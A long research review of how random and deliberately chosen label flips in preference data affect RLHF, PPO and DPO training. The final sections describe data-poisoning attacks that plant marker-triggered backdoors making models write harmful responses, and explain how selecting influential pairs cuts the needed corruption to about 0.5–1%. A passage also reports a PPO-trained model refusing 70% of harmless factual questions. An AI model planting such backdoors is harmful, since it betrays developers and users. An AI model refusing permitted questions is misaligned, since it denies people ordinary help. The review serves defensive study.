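where C depends mainly on the angle between the clusters. The flip rate ε appears only in the second formula, so the same low error bound applies at every flip rate up to the limit. With four times as many pairs, the distance between this limit and 50% roughly halves. With loosely packed clusters, the limit is lower, and the number of pairs needed for a given flip rate grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. This is the same inverse-square rule as for majority votes.

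The theorem doesn't give developers a usable limit. Its full conditions require the cluster centres to be at least about 157° apart, and at that angle another condition requires over 26 billion training pairs. Proofs of this type often have very loose constants, so the theorem is useful for showing how the limit changes with data and separation.

Im and Li tested these trends on artificial data that did not meet the formal conditions. They placed the cluster centres 120° apart, trained a linear model on 200 to 2,000 examples and repeated each setting 100 times. As predicted, accuracy stayed high at larger flip rates when the clusters were tighter or there were more examples.

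They also fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, in a single pass, on two sets of statements expressing attitudes. One set concerned a willingness to make acausal trades (deals between agents that cannot communicate), and the other a desire to remove safety precautions. The model separated the trade statements better, and accuracy on them didn't start to fall until higher flip rates. Accuracy on the safety statements began to fall much earlier, roughly in a straight line. A straight-line decline can therefore come from poor separation, even when the model has seen each pair only once.

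This makes DPO's result on Golden HH more puzzling. The reward model's accuracy suggests that the chosen and rejected responses in that dataset are easy to separate. If the theory carries over to such data, DPO should have kept most of its accuracy early in training, and the steep decline would have come later, as the model began to fit individual pairs. But the theory covers single-token responses, and the Llama test used responses of at most six tokens, so the theory may not apply to full dialogue responses.

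### The number of passes

In the first pass through the data, every pair is new evidence. A second pass adds no new evidence, but the model can fit each label more closely, including the wrong ones. It can also learn the general pattern better, so more training can either raise or lower accuracy.

Luo and colleagues tested DPO after one and two passes over the training data. They used a separate reward model to compare the trained policy's responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a DPO policy trained for two passes on clean labels. Win rates fell steadily as more labels were flipped, even though accuracy on test pairs barely changed. The second pass raised the win rate at every flip rate. With 30% of labels flipped, for example, it rose from 26.4% to 34.5%.

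If random flips only slowed training by a factor of 1 − 2ε, the win rate would depend on the number of passes multiplied by 1 − 2ε. Luo and colleagues don't make this calculation, but their results fit the prediction closely.

| Passes | Flip rate | Passes × (1 − 2ε) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.4 | 26.4% |
| 1 | 20% | 0.6 | 30.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 0.8 | 33.6% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 34.5% |
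| 1 | 0% | 1.0 | 37.8% |
| 2 | 20% | 1.2 | 41.7% |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6 | 45.9% |
| 2 | 0% | 2.0 | 50.0% |

Two training passes with 30% of labels flipped gave about the same win rate as one pass with 10% flipped. The win rate could fall while accuracy stayed the same because the model still learned which responses were better but moved less far towards writing them. Stopping training early because the labels are noisy would be a mistake in this case.

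Two passes may be too few for memorisation to do much damage, though the accuracy figures show a small sign of it. The second pass raised accuracy by 2.0 points on clean labels but lowered it by 0.9 points with 20% of labels flipped and by 0.6 points with 30% flipped. With Mistral on TL;DR, by contrast, extra passes lowered DPO's win rate. The best number of passes therefore depends on the model, data and settings, and a developer needs some clean validation data to find it.

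In another experiment, flipping labels lowered DPO's win rate only slightly. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) flipped labels in Plasma Plan, a dataset of planning tasks. DPO's win rate against Google's PaLM 2-L model was 83.0%, 81.5% and 79.6% at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%. The starting model's win rate was 47.7%, so the improvement from DPO at a 30% flip rate was still 90% as large as at 10%.

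### Learning rate and β

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects how much harm flips do. With smaller updates, errors from more batches can cancel before the weights have moved far. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* tested four learning rates at each noise level and found that the best rate was generally lower at higher noise levels. A comparison that keeps the learning rate fixed as the flip rate rises may therefore exaggerate the harm from flips.

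The Golden HH experiment used a learning rate of 0.0003 at every flip rate, 30 times the learning rate that Luo and colleagues used. Both experiments trained a small set of added weights, so the two learning rates are roughly comparable. The difference could help explain why DPO lost so much accuracy in one experiment and almost none in the other, although the models, data and β also differed.

Luo and colleagues set β to 0.01, while the Golden HH experiment used 0.1. With the smaller β, the log-ratios of the two responses must differ by 100 rather than 10 to produce a margin of 1. The policy can therefore change much more while margins are still small and all pairs are weighted about equally in the gradient. In Im and Li's theory, a β ten times smaller lets the model's weights move ten times as far before the guarantee stops holding. A small β could keep DPO accurate for longer, but the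 two experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test this.

Gao and colleagues found that raising β in DPO from 0.5 generally failed to reduce the harm from noise, even though a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model and so should limit how far wrong labels can move it. With random flips on TL;DR, a larger β sometimes lowered the win rate. More dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to discourage memorisation, clearly made the results worse.

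One explanation is that flipped labels already shrink DPO's target margins, and a larger β makes the policy move even less. These experiments also used far more pairs than the Golden HH experiment, so the model may have memorised little. The results don't rule out a benefit on a dataset of 12,000 pairs.

The settings that the reward model and DPO shared in the Golden HH experiment could also have suited the reward model but caused DPO to memorise. To test this, researchers would have to keep the flip rate fixed, vary the learning rate and the number of passes over the data for each method, and compare each method's best result.

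## What a separate reward model and on-policy training change

With 40% of the labels flipped, the reward model in the Golden HH experiment still ranked 86% of test pairs correctly, while DPO ranked barely half correctly. Yet RLHF and DPO provably reach the same policy from the same labels, right or wrong, under assumptions that real training doesn't meet. Any lasting difference between the two methods must therefore come from the failure of one of those assumptions.

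### Why RLHF and DPO should produce the same policy

The proof needs four assumptions:

- Both methods use the same pairs, reference model and β, and both minimise −log σ(h).
- The reward model can represent any reward function, and the policy can represent any distribution over responses.
- Training is exact. The reward model and DPO both reach their lowest possible loss at finite rewards, and PPO finds the best policy for the fitted rewards.
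- The labelled pairs determine the difference in reward between any two responses to a prompt.

If the reward model reaches its lowest loss with the reward function r, PPO produces the policy π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z. The implicit reward of this policy is r minus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the policy has the same margins as the reward model and therefore the same loss. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because its implicit reward would then be a reward function with a lower loss than r. Under the last assumption, only one policy has this loss, so DPO must produce it too.

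This argument holds even when the labels are wrong, whether through random flips, a bias towards long answers or deliberate tampering.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and all careful annotators prefer the first. If there are many labels and 20% of them are flipped, the reward model fits them best with a margin of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 between the responses. PPO then multiplies the odds of the better response by e^(1.39/β). DPO's loss is lowest when β times the log-odds equals 1.39, which gives the same odds. The table shows the probability that both methods assign to the better response.

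| Labels flipped | Best margin | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.999999 |
| 40% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 60% | −0.41 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

At β = 1, the policy writes the better response as often as the labels favour it. At β = 0.1, even a 60% majority of labels is enough for the policy to write the favoured response almost every time, and if most of the labels are wrong, both methods produce a policy that almost always writes the worse response.

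### Responses that no annotator compared

Real datasets contain only a few of the responses a model could write to each prompt. Suppose the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.4 each and a third response, C, a probability of 0.2, but annotators compared only A and B. With β = 1 and 20% of labels flipped, DPO's loss is lowest whenever A is four times as likely as B, whatever the probability of C. The three policies in the table therefore have the same loss. The last column gives the score for C that would lead RLHF to each policy if the reward model scored A at 0.69 and B at −0.69.

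| A | B | C | Score for C under RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | −1.34 |
| 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.81 |

The labels don't cover C, so how training changes its probability depends on the method. A reward model extrapolates to C from the features it shares with responses in the data. If C resembles A, it will probably get a score close to A's, and PPO will adjust its probability accordingly. DPO never computes a loss for C, so C's probability depends on how the updates for A and B change the weights that all three responses share.

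Those updates often lower the probability of both labelled responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies with the IPO loss on four datasets. They found that the chosen responses became less likely over time in every experiment, with the largest drop in offline training. The lost probability went to responses outside the dataset.

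Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that this makes DPO the riskier method. They prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss are ones PPO can't reach. Their counterexample has three responses, and its only preference pair ranks the first above the second. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of zero. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has zero probability, even if the policy writes the third response 90% of the time. PPO can't produce this policy, because its solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves the third response at zero.

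The counterexample depends on that zero. A language model gives every possible response a nonzero probability, so a high enough score for the third response would lead PPO to the same policy. The theorem therefore doesn't show that PPO is safe when its reward model extrapolates badly.

Xu, Fu and colleagues also ran a small test with eight prompts and eight responses. The labels agreed with a known best response to each prompt but covered only some of the pairs. Both the DPO policy and the reward model overrated some of the uncovered responses, and DPO raised the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept the probability of such responses low. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty, which PPO computes on the policy's own samples, including those unlike anything in the dataset.

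*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) gives this advantage a theoretical basis. It shows that the gap between RLHF's policy and the best policy is at most a coverage factor times the square root of the reward model's error. For this bound, the data only have to cover policies close to the reference model, whereas DPO's guarantee requires them to cover all policies. Flipped labels could still make the bound useless by increasing the reward model's error.

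The paper also proposes a hybrid method, HyPO, that trains on the original pairs with the DPO loss and uses fresh samples from the policy only to compute a KL penalty. HyPO needs no reward model or new labels, so a developer can get some of the benefit of on-policy sampling while still training directly on the flipped pairs.

### A single score or a sum of word probabilities

A reward model outputs one number for a finished response. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the response's words, with each term comparing the policy's probability for a word with the reference model's. The two are interchangeable in the proof because it assumes that both networks can represent any function. When network size and data are limited, one may be much easier to learn than the other.

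Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, explain why the policy has the harder task. Suppose the first word of a summary can lead to two endings that are equally likely under the reference model and have rewards of 0 and 2. A reward model has to learn only those two scores. The ideal policy also needs a value for the first word before it has written the ending, and that value is

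β · log( average of exp(reward/β) over the endings )

This value is 1.43 with β = 1 and 1.93 with β = 0.1. In a longer response, every word has such a value, which depends on all possible continuations and how likely the reference model is to write them. A simple rule about finished summaries can therefore become complicated when it is expressed word by word.

Shi and colleagues then drop the assumption that both models can represent their targets. They find the following results, assuming unlimited data and exact training.

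| | Reward model can represent the true rewards | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | RLHF and DPO are equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

Experiments with GPT-2 Large tested these predictions. RLHF did better than DPO when half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect. DPO did better when the whole policy was trained but only the last layers of the reward model were.

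Shi and colleagues assume that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so annotators can honestly disagree but no labels are flipped. Flipping labels changes the target that both models are trained to fit, but not what either model can represent, so the table doesn't predict which method handles flipped labels better.

Their result for limited data is more relevant. They study a two-word task in which the true reward depends on only k of d features. With n pairs, a reward model that exploits this can reach an error of about k·log(d)/n, while DPO's error is at least about d/n, because the values of the first word depend on many features even when the reward doesn't. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model's error would be about a third of DPO's, ignoring constants.

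In this proof, the reward model gets the lower error only if training restricts it to k features, which is hard to compute and which ordinary reward-model training doesn't do. Shi and colleagues also analyse a method that is easy to compute, but its error bound is too weak to guarantee an advantage over DPO at the sample sizes for which they prove DPO's minimum error. In a simpler linear model without separate words, the two approaches need the same number of pairs.

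Their experiment gives more direct support. They trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, once as a reward model and once with DPO. The reward model did better than DPO as the number of pairs fell. They didn't flip any labels, but flipping labels has a similar effect to removing data, so a method that learns more from a few clean pairs should also do better with many noisy ones.

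The two kinds of reward also learn different things from the same pairs. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that implicit rewards generalised worse than reward models, especially on unfamiliar kinds of data, although both can use the same data, loss and starting model. They also found that implicit rewards rely more on superficial cues in individual tokens.

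This could explain any difference in how the two kinds of reward respond to flipped labels. Flipped labels cancel out only if the model learns what many pairs have in common, and a model that relies on individual tokens is less likely to do so. This fits the gap between the reward model and DPO on Golden HH, but testing it would require measuring both kinds of reward on the same flipped data, with the best settings for each.

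### How PPO can exploit a reward model's errors

PPO trains the policy on whatever it writes, so an error in the reward model matters more if it concerns responses that PPO can find and reinforce. Suppose flipped labels have taught a reward model to overrate one kind of response by 1.5 points. The reference model writes such a response once in 1,000 samples, and all other responses have equal rewards. If PPO finds the exact optimum, the policy will write the overrated kind this often:

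| β | Factor on its odds | Share of the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 1,800 | 64% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 million | 99.97% |

Such a rare error would hardly lower reward accuracy. A large β limits the damage, but it also limits what the policy can learn from correct rewards. In practice, PPO may never sample the overrated response, or the developer may stop training before the policy reaches the optimum.

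Training can keep raising the reward model's score while the responses get worse, a problem researchers call reward over-optimisation. Tang and colleagues measured it with the IPO loss in both online and offline training. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, treated its judgements as the truth and used it to relabel all the training pairs. For online training, they fitted a smaller preference model to these labels and used it to rank new responses from the policy. For offline training, they applied the IPO loss directly to the relabelled pairs.

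As the policies moved away from the starting model, their win rates rose and then fell under both online and offline training. Leaving out the reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation in methods related to DPO. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and usually had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence.

All the labels in this experiment were correct by definition, but the smaller preference model still became less accurate as the policy's responses grew less like the preference model's training data. A reward model that ranks 86% of a fixed test set correctly after training on flipped labels could similarly do worse on the responses that PPO produces.

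Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, found a possible case of over-optimisation. They trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained a version of each with every label swapped, and combined the differences between their weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, the PPO version scored higher than the DPO version on both qualities, according to automatic preference models. But it refused 70% of a set of harmless factual questions, while the DPO version refused 10%.

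The PPO-trained weights also varied far more between random seeds than the DPO-trained weights. For the combined helpfulness and harmlessness directions, the average similarity between runs was 0.26 and 0.21 with PPO, and 0.999 for both with DPO. A similarity of 1 means the directions are the same. The researchers suggest that the likely cause is sensitivity to noise in the reward. They didn't vary the number of wrong labels, so PPO's own randomness could also explain the result.

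### Smaller margins and slower training

Flipped labels can hinder PPO even if the reward model still ranks every pair correctly, because they shrink the reward margins between responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect through reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two responses sampled from the policy for the same prompt. When the variance is low, good and bad responses get nearly the same reward, so PPO has little to learn from.

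"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, whether the true reward or the reward model's, grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's responses, raised to the power −1/3. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one that gives likely responses more widely spread scores. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters confirm the pattern.

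The theorem takes the reward model as given, so it doesn't depend on how many labels were wrong, though random flips can lower the variance. When margins are small, flipping labels at random with probability ε multiplies the margins by about 1 − 2ε and the variance by about (1 − 2ε)². At a flip rate of 0.2, the variance is multiplied by 0.36 and the theorem's minimum training time by 1.4. At a flip rate of 0.4, the factors are 0.04 and 2.9.

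Developers can counter this by rescaling the rewards, and many already normalise them to a standard spread. Multiplying all rewards by 5 raises their variance 25-fold, which exactly offsets a flip rate of 0.4 when margins are small. This has the same effect on the final policy as dividing β by 5. A standard DPO run keeps β fixed, so comparing it with PPO that uses normalised rewards also compares two different strengths of the KL penalty.

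Rescaling the rewards restores the margin between responses but also enlarges the errors. Suppose a reward model trained on clean labels separates two responses by 1, with a typical error of 0.1. If flipped labels reduce the margin to 0.2 and leave the error at 0.1, multiplying by 5 brings the margin back to 1 but raises the error to 0.5. Only more data or a better model would reduce the error relative to the margin.

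### Whether two stages filter errors or compound them

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) begin with a reason to doubt the two-stage approach of training a reward model and then a policy. The reward model gets all its information from the preference pairs, so passing the data through it can only lose information. Sampling from the policy adds no information about what people prefer. If the aim were to preserve everything in the labels, training directly on the pairs would be better.

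Losing information could still help if most of what is lost is errors. Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the success of online training. The best supported is that, on many tasks, recognising a good response is simpler than producing one, so the reward model can learn a simple rule for judging. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal under some simple rule, while DPO has to search a much larger space directly.

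This suggests that a reward model could filter out flipped labels. Random flips follow no rule, so a model biased toward simple rules would fit the clean majority of labels but not the errors. The policy would then train on the model's scores, which would be free of most of the errors.

A reward model should fail to filter out labeling errors that follow a simple rule. If annotators choose the longer response whenever they are in a hurry, length predicts many of the labels, and the reward model can learn to reward length more easily than quality. PPO would then produce responses longer than any in the dataset. The offline methods can learn the same bias, but they don't keep generating new responses and rewarding their length.

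*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes a stronger claim for filtering. It considers labels replaced by a coin toss with probability γ, which gives a flip rate of γ/2. It states that DPO's shortfall is at least proportional to γ, while RLHF's is at most proportional to γ² if the reward model is large enough. At γ = 0.08, ignoring constants, these bounds would be 0.08 for DPO and 0.006 for RLHF.

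This claim is hard to reconcile with the proof that RLHF and DPO are equivalent. The reward model minimises the same loss as DPO on the same labels, so with unlimited data its optimal margins are also the corrupted ones. A larger reward model would fit them more closely. RLHF could reduce the effect of wrong labels only if something other than the shared loss distinguished them from genuine disagreement between annotators. A reward model can do better than DPO with limited data, but that depends on how networks generalise and doesn't establish a gap between γ and γ².

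Theoretical work also supports the opposite view, that errors compound. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) analyses linear rewards and a simple class of policies. If the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF has an extra error that more data doesn't reduce, whereas DPO's error continues to shrink if the developer adjusts β. Shi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a weak reward model and use it to explain an experiment by Rafailov and colleagues in which DPO outperformed PPO with a GPT-2 Large reward model.

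The same explanation could apply to the film-review experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, in which PPO came last when 40% of the labels were flipped. The flipped labels would have made the reward model less accurate, and PPO could have amplified its errors. Poor PPO settings could also explain the result. Xu, Fu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO in all their comparisons on standard dialogue and coding tasks, but that its performance depended on details such as large batches and normalised advantages.

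### A linear model with corrupted labels

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, analyse both RLHF and DPO when labels are corrupted. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the policy has a matching form. For both methods, learning from pairs then becomes logistic regression, which estimates the weights by predicting each label from the difference between the two responses' features.

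They consider two kinds of corruption. In one, software flips each label with a known probability ε to protect the annotator's privacy, which is mathematically the same as random flips. In the other, an adversary inspects the data and changes up to a fraction α of the labels. Apart from a smaller term that depends on the method's settings, the error in the estimated weights is at most proportional to

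√α + √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε)

when the adversary acts before the random flips. The second part shrinks as the number of pairs n grows, and offsetting random flips again takes more pairs by the inverse-square rule. The first part doesn't depend on n, so more data with the same share of corrupted labels doesn't remove it. Quadrupling α from 4% to 16% doubles this part.

If the adversary acts after the random flips, the first part also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε). The method has to magnify each label's effect to correct for the random flips, which also magnifies the effect of the adversary's changes. Ordinary mistakes followed by deliberate tampering could therefore do more damage than you would expect from the two flip rates separately.

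RLHF and DPO share all these terms. According to Zhou and colleagues, the key difference is how well the data must cover the possible responses. RLHF's bound depends on coverage of the comparison policy, for example the best one, while DPO's depends on the worst coverage across all policies in the class, which can be much poorer. When coverage is poor, the same label errors could therefore do more harm under DPO.

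The better bound is for a version of RLHF that considers all reward functions reasonably consistent with the data and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable one, a strategy called pessimism. PPO instead uses a single fitted reward model and relies on the KL penalty for caution. Zhou and colleagues give upper bounds, so a larger bound for DPO doesn't prove that its actual error is larger. They cite *The Importance of Online Data* for the proof that broad coverage is needed.

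When the data cover every direction in the feature space well, the corrupted-label term in RLHF's bound is proportional to α instead of √α, and maximising the estimated reward without pessimism is enough to achieve this bound. In that case, the theory doesn't support attributing RLHF's robustness to pessimism.

### Separating the reward model from on-policy sampling

Tang and colleagues came close to separating the effects of PPO's two additions, the explicit reward model and the fresh samples. They saved every pair of responses from online training with the preference model's labels, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. The new policy was trained on the same responses and labels as the online policy, but in an order that didn't follow the changes in its own outputs.

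On three of the four datasets, probably all but Chat Arena, training on the shuffled data did little better than ordinary offline training and didn't match online training. With the IPO loss, then, an explicit preference model and a wider range of responses weren't enough to match online training. It also mattered that the policy trained on its own current responses, although they didn't have to be perfectly up to date, since a small amount of shuffling did no harm. Zhang's 2026 experiments on iterative DPO suggest a larger role for the explicit preference model.

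In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the original labels were perfect, so a preference model trained on them could only introduce errors. If some labels were flipped, the model could remove errors, and the result could be different. If the reward model from the 40% condition on Golden HH relabelled new pairs of the same kind, about 14% of the labels would be wrong, compared with 40% of the originals. But the remaining errors would all come from one model and may share a pattern that DPO would learn, whereas random flips can cancel out.

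The experiment also suggests that implicit reward accuracy is a poor test of a finished policy. The online policies had higher win rates than the offline ones, but their implicit rewards ranked slightly less than half of the dataset's pairs correctly, compared with 60 to 70% for the offline policies. Among the offline runs, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. If Kong and colleagues had measured the implicit reward accuracy of a PPO-trained policy, it might have been close to chance even if the policy wrote well.

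A direct test would start with one set of flipped pairs and train four policies:

1. DPO on the original labels
2. DPO on the same responses, relabelled by a reward model trained on the flipped pairs
3. DPO on fresh responses from the policy, labelled by that reward model
4. PPO with the same reward model

Comparing the first two policies would show the effect of the reward model, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of on-policy sampling. The fourth would show whether PPO itself adds anything. Such comparisons are harder to find because the research is split into separate lines. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) lists earlier work on robust online RLHF under adversarial attacks, while most of the offline work it lists deals with random noise.

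"Online DPO with noisy labels" can also mean two different experiments. In one, people label fresh responses and make independent mistakes, so each new batch adds evidence and the errors can cancel out over time. In the other, a reward model trained on flipped pairs supplies the labels and repeats the same mistakes in every batch. Gao and colleagues came closer to the first in their DPO experiments, because they flipped labels independently on responses from the starting model. But they sampled those responses only once, so their results don't show what happens when sampling continues during training.

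## Labels corrupted on purpose

An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can flip more than half of those on prompts that contain a planted marker while changing very few labels overall. PPO and DPO perform about equally when their data is corrupted in the same way. The attack said to succeed against DPO at 0.5% corruption was designed for DPO, while the one reported to need 4% against PPO chose its pairs at random, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

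### Why a few chosen flips can do so much harm

When an attacker swaps the labels on every prompt that contains a marker, there are no correctly labelled pairs with that marker to counteract the swapped ones. Xu and colleagues build the 50% limit into their proposed loss, which uses an estimate, for each pair, of the probability that its labels are swapped. A pair with a probability of 0.5 has no weight, and above 0.5 the loss favours the response labelled rejected.

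Clean pairs still affect marked prompts indirectly, because a marked prompt resembles an ordinary one in every other way. In a simple linear model, let a be the margin of the better response on ordinary prompts and a + b the margin on marked prompts, so that b is what the model has learned about the marker. Suppose 4% of pairs have the marker and a flipped label. At the start all pairs contribute equally to the gradient, so the first update moves a by 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92 and b by −0.04, in arbitrary units. The margin on marked prompts therefore rises by 0.88, and the model favours the better response even when the marker is present.

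Under DPO, clean pairs influence training less as their margin grows. The margin on prompts with the marker therefore starts to fall once the margin on ordinary prompts reaches about 2.5, and it eventually becomes negative. When only 0.5% of pairs are corrupted, the fall starts when the margin on ordinary prompts is about 4.6, which takes much more training to reach. The reward model in RLHF is trained with the same loss, so it can learn the marker in the same way.

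Chosen flips can also reinforce each other. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses DPO for log-linear policies, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each response's probability. It proves that flipping a pair shifts the gradient by the same vector at every stage of training, which fits the earlier calculation that a flip changes a pair's pull by 1 at every margin. The vector's direction depends on how the two responses differ. Together, 100 flips of equal strength shift the gradient 100 times as far as a single flip if they all point the same way, but only 10 times as far if their directions are unrelated. Chosen flips can therefore add up to a new signal, whereas random flips mainly shrink the signal from the clean pairs.

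### PPO and DPO with the same corrupted data

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, trained models on the 42,537 preference pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dialogues. Each attack aimed to make the model write harmful responses. A reward model trained on clean data then rated the trained models' responses to 200 test prompts. These results therefore describe finished policies, unlike the PPO figures for Golden HH.

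The direct comparison of PPO and DPO used data with 10% corrupted at random and set β to 0.1 for both methods. The reward model and PPO were each trained for one pass through the data, so DPO was trained for two. PPO and DPO performed similarly.

The test used only one corruption rate, 10%, and the published result doesn't make clear whether the corrupted prompts had a marker. If they had none, flipping 10% of labels at random would probably do little harm to either policy, but if they had one, 10% is at least twice the rate at which the attack already worked, so both policies could have been close to the maximum effect. Either way, the test could have missed a real difference between PPO and DPO at other rates.

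In the attack Pathmanathan and colleagues study, the attacker picks preference pairs at random, then adds a marker to each one's prompt and swaps its label, so the flip rate on marked prompts is 100%. They find that the attack takes hold in both DPO and PPO when about 4 to 5% of pairs are corrupted, and conclude that DPO is no more vulnerable than PPO to this kind of corruption.

They then selected the pairs they expected to influence DPO the most. The table shows the results after five passes. Each score is the clean reward model's rating of responses to prompts without the marker minus its rating of responses to prompts with the marker, so a higher score means a stronger attack.

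| DPO-trained model | 0.5% random | 0.5% selected | 1% random | 1% selected | 4% random | 5% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 | 3.02 | 4.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.58 | 4.57 | 3.01 | 3.57 |
| Gemma-7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 1.80 | 5.00 | 5.25 | 6.27 |

With 0.5% of the data corrupted, swapping the labels of randomly chosen pairs had almost no effect on any of the three models, while swapping those of selected pairs clearly affected all of them. A randomly chosen pair may have two nearly equal responses, or a label that was already wrong, so swapping its label has little effect on what the model learns.

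Longer training also strengthened the attack, as the linear model predicts. With 4% of pairs corrupted at random, the score for Llama-2 rose from 0.41 after two passes to 3.02 after five. A lower β also made the model more vulnerable.

Attacks without a marker needed far more corrupted data than attacks with one. On Mistral, flipping a selected 25% of the labels did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random. Labels carry no information when half are flipped at random, so the selected 25% must have cancelled most of the effect of the other 75%. If the pairs' effects add up, each selected pair had about three times the influence of an average remaining pair. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider an attack on this scale impractical.

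A marker also makes corrupted pairs easy for the model to fit. After training Mistral with 5% of the data corrupted, the researchers searched the 10% of pairs with the highest loss and missed most of the corrupted ones. About 60% of the pairs selected for corruption were in the 10% with the lowest loss. Unlike random flips, which contradict the general pattern, these pairs follow a second pattern that the model had learned well.

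### The contrast between 0.5% and 4%

Pathmanathan and colleagues state in their abstract that an attacker must corrupt at least 4% of the preference data to succeed against PPO-based methods, but as little as 0.5% against DPO. Their introduction gives the PPO figure as 3 to 4%. That figure comes from *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2024), in which Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed that corrupted preference data can plant a hidden harmful behaviour in a model trained with RLHF.

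The DPO figure is also somewhat low. By the clean reward model's ratings after five passes, corrupting a selected 0.5% of the data had less effect than corrupting a random 4%: 81% as much on Llama-2, 54% on Mistral and 47% on Gemma. Corrupting a selected 1% had about the same effect as a random 4% on Llama-2 and Gemma, and a stronger effect on Mistral.

GPT-4's ratings of Llama-2 support the lower figure better. On a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful, the model scored 3.42 after five passes with 0.5% of labels selected for corruption, and 3.43 with 4% corrupted at random. But it scored only 2.93 with 5% corrupted at random, which suggests that these ratings vary by several tenths for reasons other than the attack. It is fairer to say that selecting which labels to corrupt reduced the share needed to attack DPO by a factor of about four, from 4% to 1%.

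The comparison with PPO has a more basic problem, because the attack changes along with the training method.

| Corruption | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% at random | Similar to DPO | Similar to PPO |
| Marked prompts, random pairs | Takes hold at about 4–5% | Takes hold at about 4–5% |
| Marked prompts, pairs selected for their effect on DPO | No result | Takes hold at about 0.5–1% |

The headline result compares the PPO entry in the second row with the DPO entry in the third. The pairs were selected using a model trained with DPO on clean data, so the selection was tuned to DPO. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, the earlier work on PPO tried one way of selecting pairs and gained nothing from it. They suspect that training in two stages protects PPO, but they list finding the influential pairs for PPO as future work. Attacks on PPO may be less efficient only because nobody has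 optimised them as carefully.

Reward models are vulnerable to optimised attacks. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) analyses the smallest number of label flips needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. Its method can also turn an existing set of corrupted labels into one that produces the same reward function with fewer flips. A published attack on RLHF may therefore use more flips than necessary.

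The attacker in the DPO experiments also had unusually good information, including the clean dataset and the model that the developer would train. The most influential pairs differed between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, but Llama-2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who didn't know which model would be trained would probably need to corrupt more than 1% of the labels.

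### DPO, SLiC-HF and IPO on PoisonBench

The PoisonBench benchmark provides a more controlled comparison, but only among offline methods. Fu and colleagues corrupted the labels on marked prompts in Anthropic's dialogues so that models would learn to answer those prompts less helpfully or less harmlessly. They then trained Llama-2-7B on the data with DPO, IPO, SLiC-HF and two other losses, and scored the responses with a reward model. Attack success is the drop in score on marked prompts, compared with a model trained by the same method on clean data. The shift without the marker is the change in score on ordinary prompts, in either direction.

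| Method | Attack success: helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Shift without marker: helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 | 22.72 | 29.96 | 12.32 | 0.69 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 19.55 | 28.43 | 9.04 | 0.25 |
| IPO | 29.53 | 15.85 | 22.69 | 21.36 | 1.86 |

IPO had the lowest average attack success, 7.3 points below DPO's, while DPO and SLiC-HF were nearly equal. Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO resists the attack partly because it overfits less than DPO.

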